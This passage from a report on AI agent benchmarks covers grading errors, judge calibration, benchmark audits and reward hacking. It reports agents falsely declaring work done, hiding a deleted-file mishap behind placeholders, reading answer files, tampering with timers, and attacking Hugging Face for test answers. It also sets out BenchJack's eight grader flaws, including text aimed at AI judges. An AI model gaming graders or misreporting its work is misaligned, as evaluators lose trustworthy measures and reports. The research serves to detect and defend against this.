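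OpenAI has since published a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which can't be compared with the 20.6% for full completion. An agent could score 72.6% by doing nearly three-quarters of every task and finishing none. The best partial score in June was 54.8%, but the two partial scores are comparable only if OpenAI used the same release of the tasks, step limit and tools.

A finished task can also have harmful side effects. In a separate safety check, an agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key stored in one of its files. Another agent noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

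### Tasks that people find easy

As on the Remote Labor Index, some tasks that are quick for people remain hard for agents. OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as easy for people if it took them less than 30 minutes. It counts a task as easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%, and hard if they averaged below 30%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Of the tasks that took people more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents.

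The exact percentages are uncertain because the group of easy tasks is small. At most about 33 of the 108 tasks take people less than an hour, and fewer take less than half an hour. The team also says its cut-offs are only illustrative.

One cause is that agents see the screen through screenshots. On a booking website in OSWorld 2.0, an advertisement drifts across the page. Most people can easily follow it with the mouse and close it. The agent takes a screenshot and correctly works out where the close button is, but the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks.

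Agents also have trouble judging whether visual work is right. In one task, agents had to turn an engineering drawing into a 3D model of a bracket. They read the dimensions and produced a plausible model with incorrect geometry.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran into similar problems when he tried to get agents to do his own job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how he asked them to transfer a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, a tedious task that takes him about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Ho found this task far less demanding than building an interactive website for an economic model, yet he expected agents to take longer to master the transfer. The trial involved a single user in February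 2026, so it is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

### Finding out what the job is

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places coding agents in a simulated software company where they have to find the information they need, which most test tasks provide. Each of the 101 assignments involves a different software project. The agent starts with a short handover note and can question 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom knows only certain things. It has to work out the requirements, resolve contradictions and change the program. Hidden tests then check the result.

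*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed seven and eight of 101 assignments, respectively. The requirements for each assignment were spread over six colleagues on average. Both models passed about 63% of the tests that failed before a code change and should pass after it.

Compounding alone could produce a gap this large. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each of them 63% of the time, it would finish only 6% of assignments. Real requirements aren't independent, and a single requirement may have many tests, but completing fewer than 8% of assignments doesn't by itself prove that agents are worse at meeting each requirement on long jobs.

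In Xuan's analysis of individual requirements, Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents failed to return to questions they had left open, and they left work unfinished after learning what it involved.

To test how much the missing information mattered, Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments than before. The models are therefore weak at gathering information, but fixing that would not be enough for them to finish the work. With so few completed assignments, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

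A simulated colleague is also an imperfect substitute for a real one, who might volunteer a requirement that nobody had asked about or be unavailable. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, notes that the experiment doesn't show how often agents would fail with real colleagues and deadlines.

Agents also struggle with long jobs outside programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks from office projects that last several weeks and include thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 came first, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. These omissions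 are harder for a manager to catch, because the work looks finished and she would have to read the same sources to notice them.

### When the instructions change

New information often contradicts what an agent has already done. In an OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is handling another request, and a later message changes the budget and the supplier. Agents tended to keep following the old rules. They could mostly manage the clicks and calculations, but they had stopped treating the chat as a source of instructions.

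DeliverBench tests agents on whole projects, including audits, legal contracts and drug safety reports. Thirteen professionals helped rebuild the projects from real materials. Nearly two-thirds of the input files arrive after the agent has started. In a financial project, a client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The model GLM 5.2 recorded the right figure in a note about changes to the workbook but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. In an interior design project, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that the client no longer wanted a dressing table but still listed keeping it as a current decision.

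In both cases the agent had read and understood the correction but had not applied it to everything it affected. In an audit project, all seven systems directly addressed the reviewer's comments, but only four carried the changes through to the other affected documents, and only one made those changes traceable between files.

Claude Opus 5 had the best average score for finished projects, 65.0 out of 100, compared with 79.8 for the individual parts. The other six systems also scored lower on the finished projects, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. On one project, Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the parts and 54.6 on the final package. The final grading also covers whether the files agree with each other and whether the client could use them as a set, so some of the drop reflects these additional requirements. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much the work deteriorated over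 time.

### Checking the work and stopping too soon

Agents often declare work finished when it isn't. On SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests. A client who receives such a report has to check everything, because she can't tell which requirements were actually met.

In OSWorld 2.0, agents did some checking but rarely acted on the results. Verification took up about 10% of their activity, while recovering from and repairing errors took up less than 7% for every model. The agents had more than a few errors to repair, since they failed to complete about four-fifths of the tasks or more. In some cases, an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

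Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the same weakness on much larger jobs in *SWE-Marathon*, a suite of 20 software projects such as writing a C compiler from scratch and building a working copy of the chat program Slack. They estimate that each project would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while agents get two to ten hours. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each project, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

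Desai and colleagues observed reward hacking, but they also attribute many failures to agents that tested their work poorly, stopped too early or declared a task impossible. Every project has a working solution written by a person, so all of them are possible in principle, though a person may have needed far more time than the agent had. Most projects also include visible tests that the agent can run as often as it likes. Agents that stop early under these conditions are misjudging when they are done, and a larger budget alone won't fix that.

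Agents may do better when progress is easy to measure. In *Multi-step SWE*, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.8% of its attempts at optimisation tasks, compared with 17.8% across the whole suite. In these tasks, the program must be correct and run faster than a reference solution. An agent can time a program after every change, but it can't directly test for a requirement it has forgotten. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the optimisation tasks may also be easier in other ways.

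### What a 65% score meant at Epoch AI

Epoch AI repeated Ho's experiment on a larger scale in October 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. They graded the results against the standards they expect of employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

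Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The report might have met many of the criteria for structure and presentation, but its main conclusion was wrong. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a graph too cluttered to read easily, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

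A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean the agent saved 65% of the work. If a report takes an employee ten hours to write, and she can check an agent's draft in two and correct it in three, she saves half her time. But if the errors are so subtle that checking takes eight hours and correcting takes four, writing the report herself would have been faster. Ho had this problem in February, when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on a draft article and concluded that he would rather start from scratch.

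The average also understates progress. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If the task had stayed in with a score of 100% and the same weight as each of the five remaining kinds of work, the average would have been about 71%. Dropping tasks as soon as agents master them keeps the test difficult, but the score could then stay at 65% for years while agents take over more of the work.

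### How people would do

None of these suites measures how often people would fully complete the same tasks under the same conditions. OSWorld 2.0 has the most evidence about people, since two annotators did each task and recorded their times to find faults in the tasks, but the main results include no human success rate. For SWE-Marathon, people wrote the reference solutions, but the working times are estimates. DeliverBench's projects come from work that professionals delivered, although nobody is reported to have redone the test versions for comparison. Xuan's abstract gives results for eleven models and none for people. At Epoch AI, 100% is the standard managers expect, which employees may not always reach.

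This matters because small errors add up for people too. A careful person who passed each of 27 independent checkpoints 98% of the time would fully complete only 58% of such tasks. The OSWorld 2.0 annotators' work makes it very likely that skilled people would beat Opus 4.8's 20.6%, but the right human score to compare it with may be well below 100%.

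## How finished work is graded and how grading errors change the score

All of these scores depend on a grader that can tell good work from bad. Graders sometimes pass bad work and fail good work. When agents seldom succeed, a grader that is right about most projects can still produce a success rate more than double the true one.

Benchmarks use four main kinds of grader. A test program runs the agent's code and checks how it behaves. A state check inspects the files, settings or database records the agent leaves behind. A rubric splits the job into criteria, which a person or an AI model marks one by one. A judge, either a person or an AI model, decides whether the work as a whole is good enough.

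| Grader | Main cost | Agreement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test program | Writing the tests; each run is then cheap | Same verdict every time, unless a test depends on timing or chance | Accepts code whose faults no test covers |
| State check | Building and maintaining the environment | Same verdict every time, unless the environment changes | Credits a result the agent did nothing to achieve, or rejects a valid alternative |
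| Rubric | Experts' time to write the criteria, then marking | High on specific pass-or-fail criteria, lower on partial credit | Accepts work that meets every criterion but is still poor |
| Judge | Time spent on every piece of work | Varies widely with the type of work | People apply different standards; AI judges miss faults below the surface |

### Test programs and state checks

Code that passes a test program may still be unacceptable to the people who would have to use it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a program. Each was meant to fix an issue from SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 reported software issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. After adjusting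 for inconsistency in their decisions, METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

Some of these fixes left the original problem unsolved or broke other parts of the program, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour can't detect. The tests seemed to reject valid work only rarely. The maintainers also reviewed failed fixes for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one.

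People are inconsistent graders too. The same maintainers reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. With only 47 fixes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so "about half" is a rough figure. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their work after a review, which human programmers usually can.

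A test program can also miss errors because its tests are too similar. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors on random numbers. The numbers vary, but the arrays that hold them always have the same shape and memory layout. As a result, KernelBench passed code that would fail on other arrays, which inflated the share of programs graded as correct by about 31 percentage points.

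State checks can also go wrong when the environment changes. In the original OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working properly because live websites had changed their addresses, layout or functions. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the best open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

### Why open-ended work needs judgement

A script can grade a bug fix by testing the program's behaviour, but it cannot grade a bathroom redesign this way because no script can list every acceptable result. A rubric is a compromise that replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index and found them inadequate, especially for design, because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They chose instead to compare each deliverable as a whole with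 the professional's work.

Human grading takes a lot of time. Judges on the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable. With three judges for each of the 240 projects, that comes to about 137 hours per agent. OpenAI's GDPval takes even longer to judge. According to *GDPval* (2025), experts took over an hour to compare the deliverables for a task, so judging each of the 220 public tasks once would take more than 220 hours. Human judges have to repeat this work for every new model, whereas a test program can be rerun with almost no effort.

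Experts also disagree with each other. On GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, while an experimental AI grader agreed with experts on 66%. On the Remote Labor Index, judges compared deliverables from two agents and decided which was better or whether they were equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one judge called the deliverables equal and another preferred one of them.

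AI models can mark some rubrics nearly as reliably as people. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, an AI grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of pass-or-fail criteria, and the raters agreed with each other on 99.8%. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports much weaker agreement on partial credit. Human and AI scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean an identical order), and the AI grader gave scores 6.4 percentage points higher on average. Its scores were within ten points of a person's 40% of the time, but two people's scores were that close only 46.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because partial credit is hard to award, even for people.

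Verdicts on whole tasks can be unreliable even when agreement on single criteria is high. If a grader marks each criterion correctly 96.2% of the time and its errors are independent, it will mark every criterion correctly on a 20-criterion task only 46% of the time. These errors matter most when measuring full completion, because a single wrong mark can turn a pass into a failure.

### How grading errors change a score

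Let s be the share of projects an agent really completes, m the share of good work the grader rejects, and f the share of bad work it accepts. Then:

observed score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

The first term is the good work that passes, and the second is the bad work that passes. Suppose s is 8%, m is 5% and f is 12%, where m and f are error rates made up for illustration. Out of 1,000 projects, the agent completes 80, and the judge accepts 76 of them. The judge also accepts about 110 of the 920 failures. The observed score is about 19%, more than twice the true rate, and most of the accepted projects are bad.

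When few attempts actually succeed, false acceptances cause most of the error in the score because there is much more bad work to accept than good work to reject. If the judge in the example stopped rejecting good work, the score would hardly change, but halving its false acceptances would lower the score to about 13%.

Grading errors lower the scores of strong agents. With the same judge, an agent that completes 90% of projects would score about 87%, because nearly all its work is good and the judge's main mistake is rejecting some of it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors cancel when the true completion rate s equals f / (m + f), which is about 71% here. An imperfect judge therefore overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones, which makes progress look slower than it is.

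Testers who know both error rates can work backwards to the true score:

s = (observed score − f) / (1 − m − f)

Statisticians have used this correction for medical tests since the 1970s. To estimate m and f, testers need a sample of work that both people and the AI judge have graded. Small mistakes in these estimates matter when success is rare. If the testers in the example had estimated f at 10% instead of 12%, their corrected score would have been about 10% instead of 8%.

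### An AI judge on the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to replace the people who grade the Remote Labor Index. This judge opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work. The center calibrated it on results from Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of these models' projects overall, and the center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. It then used the judge to grade two newer models.

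| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models (calibration) | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Matching the overall rate was a weak form of calibration, because it didn't require the judge to accept the right projects. A judge that rejected half of the good work and accepted 1.7% of the bad work would also have matched the 3.3% rate.

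The judge became much more lenient towards bad work. It accepted about 3% of the earlier models' projects, so it can't have accepted much more than 3% of their failures. For GPT-5.5, the percentages correspond to 15 projects that people accepted and 43 that the AI judge accepted. Even if those 43 included all 15 good ones, the judge accepted at least 28 of the 225 failures, or about 12%. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives at least 11%. The true figures could be higher, because the center reports only overall acceptance rates.

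The center's explanation is that judging this work properly requires the same skills the agents lack. A judge has to open files in professional software, use it competently and evaluate the work as a client would. For example, a judge would have to open the 3D project to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom render didn't show the 3D model in it. This may also explain why the judge did worse on newer AI models. An empty file or an eight-second video is easy to spot, but newer models' failures are more often hidden in work that looks convincing.

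The judge still put both new models well above the older ones, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one. The center concludes that the judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring how much work agents can do. The formula shows why a ranking can stay correct even when scores are inflated. If m and f are the same for every agent and add up to less than 100%, a better agent always gets a higher expected score, though the gaps shrink. People put Opus 4.8 five projects ahead of GPT-5.5 and the AI judge put it only two ahead, so the judge only narrowly ranked these two models in the same order as people did.

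If a judge's error rates differ between the models it grades, their ranking can reverse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as J = 1 − m − f, where m and f are its two error rates. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad work equally often. On biology questions, a judge based on Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.53 when it graded answers from the small model Qwen 2.5, but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. A judge from another company, Mistral, showed a similar difference, so the relationship between the two Gemma models can't be the whole explanation. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

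Fiedler therefore recommends checking a judge's error rates separately for each model. For the Remote Labor Index, people would have to grade a sample of every new model's work, which gives up part of the saving from using an AI judge. The sample would also need to be fairly large, because a model that completes only 8% of projects provides few good ones to check the judge on.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

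Even an accurate grader gives a misleading score if the task is faulty. Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of their faults. The first part checks whether an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure (task validity). The second checks whether a passing grade means the agent succeeded (outcome validity). The third covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and comparisons with suitable baselines.

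Benchmark makers should write a program that solves each task, to prove that the task is possible, and clear away everything left over from one task before the next begins. They should investigate any agent that fails easy tasks or passes only hard ones, since this often points to a bug. A state check should accept every valid result and detect changes the agent shouldn't have made. Anyone who uses an AI judge should publish evidence of its accuracy.

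The clearest failure they found was in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse, and the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help customers scored 35%.

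An agent that always gave up would score only 8% on OSWorld, which also includes impossible tasks. Running an agent that does nothing is easy, and publishing its score beside the others would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench immediately.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. These counts don't show how wrong the scores were. Faults in WebArena's grading inflated its scores by 1.4% to 5.2%, far too little to explain the original gap between people and agents. In contrast, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by overwriting the tests.

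Fixing such faults can change results substantially. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked that the pause command appeared in the database's log, but not that the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. Correcting this and another fault removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points.

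### Auto Benchmark Audit

Checking benchmarks by hand is slow, and the experts who write a task often overlook their own assumptions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent that does this checking. It uses Claude Opus 4.7 to read each task's instructions, environment and grading code, and to report any faults along with the files that contain the evidence. For example, the instructions may say to sort records without giving the order that the test requires.

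The tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), where answers are easier to check. They affected 20.6% of tasks that test agents and tool use, 38.4% of professional tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks.

Like other graders, the auditor makes both kinds of error. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. It also missed 7 of the 21 faults for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed corrections. False alarms make the 25.7% figure too high and missed faults make it too low, but these samples are too small to show which effect is larger.

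Without records of agents attempting the tasks, the tool identified on average only about 53% of the major faults that it found with them. The main survey didn't use such records, so it probably missed many faults that appear only when an agent runs. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether seeing an agent fail made the tool too quick to blame the task, and concluded that agents' failures did not drive the additional findings.

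Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' ranks. This suggests that faulty tasks made agents seem less capable than they are, although removing hard but fair tasks would also raise scores. The survey excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, so it does not estimate faults in tasks graded on a judge's overall opinion.

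### When audits are wrong

A bug in an audit's own software can also produce a false finding. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented this in their own audit, which covered five safety benchmarks and two small language models. They changed each question in some ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as different formatting, and in others that should. Only the second kind of change should affect the results of a good test.

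On two of the benchmarks, one formatting change never reached the scoring program, so the scores stayed exactly the same. This would have looked like evidence that formatting didn't matter. In another case, the software marked the stereotyped answers on a social bias test as correct, so a model that chose the stereotype almost every time appeared to be 99% accurate and very fair.

One fault appeared while the team was repairing another. The new scoring program considered only the 50 most likely next words, and on most questions neither of the two possible answers was among them. In those cases, the program defaulted to the more common answer and still reported plausible numbers. Li and colleagues noticed the fault only because they inspected the underlying probabilities. They recommend that auditors publish a history of the errors they found and how each one changed the results.

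Their study shows that such failures happen but not how common they are, because it covers one team's software and only ten combinations of model and benchmark. It didn't test the Agentic Benchmark Checklist or Auto Benchmark Audit, which work differently. The most important findings from those two are also easier to verify. Anyone can run a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, and Auto Benchmark Audit independently flagged two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had cited as examples of unreliable grading. The criticism applies more to the overall figure of 25.7%, which depends on thousands of AI verdicts that nobody has checked individually.

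## How agents can score without doing the work

A faulty grader can inflate the score of an agent that is honestly trying to do its task. The score can rise much further if the agent looks for the fault and exploits it. In the extreme case, an agent gets full marks on a whole test suite without doing any of the work.

### Mistakes, shortcuts, hacking and cheating

Suppose an agent has to put the totals from a folder of invoices into a table, and a grader compares the table with the correct figures. An agent that misreads a digit makes an honest mistake, even if the grader fails to notice. An agent that uses an existing invoice-reading program instead of writing its own takes a legitimate shortcut, provided the task allows it. An agent that finds the grader's answer file and copies the figures is reward hacking. If the company that built the agent puts the correct totals in its instructions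 before the test, the company is cheating, and the agent may just be following those instructions.

A single run can contain more than one of these. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents for command-line work, gives a real example that also involves invoices. The agent accidentally deleted the original documents, created placeholder files with the same names, and filled in the table by hand. It reasoned that the grader would probably check only the final state. In another run, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but took the key from the program instead. It described this as cheating but still submitted the result. Both runs scored zero.

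Whether a shortcut is legitimate can depend on the purpose of the task. Looking up a published solution is sensible for a programmer with a real problem to fix, but it defeats a test of whether an agent can find the solution itself. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched the records of its past tests for such cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, the center found that GPT-5 had used answers or walkthroughs from the internet three times and o3 once, and it found no cases among nine other models.

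Some behaviour is hard to classify even with a full record of the run. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, wrongly believing the answers were on the machine. METR still counted this as reward hacking because the agents had probably learned the habit in training. It left out another task on which agents used forbidden operations, because they might have forgotten the rule.

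### Why the grader can be the easier target

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including tricks that earn the same score as doing the work.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task. In 950 of them it works honestly and succeeds 10% of the time, which gives 95 successes. In the other 50 it tries to trick the grader and succeeds 90% of the time, which gives 45. Tricks make up 5% of the attempts but 32% of the successes. If the model then uses tricks in 32% of its attempts, they will account for 81% of the successes in the next round. Real training is more gradual, but it also makes tricks more common whenever they are more likely to succeed than honest work.

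On SWE-Marathon, the suite of 20 very large software projects, Desai and colleagues found that attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same project.

In METR's tests, agents receive no reward for a high score. METR therefore thinks they learned to exploit graders in training and do the same in its tests because the tests resemble training.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two causes of reward hacking, though they overlap. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing, as when a call centre pays a bonus for short calls, and the fix is to change what is rewarded. In other cases the score is reasonable but the environment lets the agent bypass the task, for example by reading an unprotected answer file, and the fix is to close that loophole.

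### Eight flaws that let agents skip the task

The most systematic study of these gaps is *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, by Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (May 2026). It presents BenchJack, an AI tool that looks for ways to get a high score on a benchmark without doing its tasks. The researchers began with known cases of reward hacking, sorted the underlying design flaws into eight classes, and wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark makers. The table describes each class and gives one remedy from the checklist.

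| Flaw | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the grader and can change what the grader uses | Run the grader on a separate machine |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solution | Keep answers out of the agent's files |
| Running the agent's input | The grader executes text from the agent as a program | Treat everything the agent submits as data |
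| Instructions to an AI judge | The agent's answer contains text that the judge may obey | Mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends |
| Loose text matching | An answer passes because the right word appears somewhere in it | Require an exact or nearly exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader skips a check or treats a crash as something other than a failure | Run an agent that does nothing and investigate any points it earns |
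| Trusting the agent's records | The grader takes results from a file or log that the agent could have written | Check that nobody has altered the grading files |
| Too many permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access that the task doesn't require | Grant only what the task needs |

Several of these flaws are harmless alone but serious in combination. An agent with internet access can look up the answers if someone has published them, and one with administrator rights can turn a small gap in the grader into complete control of the score.

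### Rules for a fair exploit

Anyone who controls the test computer can get a perfect score by editing the results, but that doesn't reveal a flaw in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore required every exploit to run through the benchmark's official starting program and a standard or minimal harness. An exploit could use only the information a model would see and the actions it could take during the test. It could not change the benchmark beforehand or rely on a tester's setup mistakes.

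BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the agent's work reaches the grader. It then looks for each of the eight flaws, writes an exploit and runs it. A high score shows that the flaw is real and is more convincing than a warning from an AI reviewer. If a suite is expensive to run, the tool can try the exploit on a representative sample of tasks.

The rules leave BenchJack with one large advantage over an ordinary agent, because it studies the grader's code before the test begins. An ordinary agent would have to discover the same weakness from inside the environment during a task. The rules also seem somewhat loose for WebArena, which uses an AI judge for some of its tasks. In BenchJack's full exploit, the script that stands in for the tested model also answers the requests meant for the judge. A real model could not arrange that, so WebArena's result may overstate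 what an agent could achieve.

### Ten benchmarks, 219 flaws

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. The tool reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. Nine of the exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks differ too much for a single trick to work on all of them. The exploit still passed every task in AgentBench's database section.

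The number of flaws in a benchmark matters less than how many tasks each one affects. Most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark. A hundred single-task flaws might reduce a benchmark's accuracy by a few points, but one benchmark-wide flaw can make it worthless. The benchmark-wide flaws were mostly poor isolation and reliance on records that the agent could alter, and each contributed to exploits on four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in the same environment as the agent's code, and that code can change the reported results.

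*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports similar results from an earlier project by the Berkeley team, whose exploits scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack later scored above 90% on OSWorld, so the earlier 73% reflected the limits of the first exploit rather than a sound part of the benchmark.

These results show that such exploits are possible, but not that the scores on public leaderboards came from them. If agents routinely used general flaws like these, many would score close to 100%. Instead, scores on most suites have risen gradually and differ widely between models.

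According to Wang and colleagues, the model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying known fixes from the projects' version histories. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%. It might have solved some of those tasks without access to the fixes, so its real ability on the suite probably lies between the two figures. The inflated score was harder to spot than a perfect one would have been because 81.4% looked plausible.

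### What agents do unprompted

BenchJack's makers instructed it to look for exploits, but METR reported in June 2025 that agents were exploiting METR's own graders without being told to. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, it found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned that, and interfered with the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

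Wang and colleagues cite METR's work as showing that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of runs. But that figure applies to RE-Bench, a handful of machine-learning research tasks, where METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR suggests o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks were also harder and the harness was different.

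Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this behaviour. METR showed o3 the model's own plan for the graphics-processor task and asked ten times whether it was what the user wanted, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented that task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still planned to hack the grader in 14 of 20 attempts.

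The people who took METR's tests almost never used reward hacking, even though METR paid them more for higher scores. METR knew of only one case, besides a few people who started their clocks late. A comparison with people therefore favours the agents unless evaluators find and remove reward hacking.

Later tests found the same behaviour in newer models. The UK government's AI safety institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five used prohibited actions or other shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Axios' *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a safety test attacked Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data), found test answers and tried to manipulate the scoring.

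*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. In each task, the agent must build a machine-learning model that makes good predictions, but the data contain a planted leak, such as near-copies of the test examples in the training data. Judges classified the final work as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. The figure was 82.5% for one kind of leak and 16.3% for a task in which the data contained no real pattern to learn. Reminding agents that their results had to be valid did not reliably reduce the hacking. Agents hacked less when they had more data, possibly because a real pattern was then easier to find. Since every task contained a planted shortcut, 57.1% is not an estimate of how often agents hack ordinary tests.

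### Attempts on SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon gives a better idea of how often agents try to exploit a well-defended test. Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 runs with the help of an AI judge that scored each agent's actions for suspicion. In 13.8% of runs, the agent did something that looked like part of an exploit, such as probing the grader or reading a solution file. In 132 runs (10.2%), the agent submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the grader, but none of these submissions earned any credit.

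| Model | Runs | Attempted an exploit | Submitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
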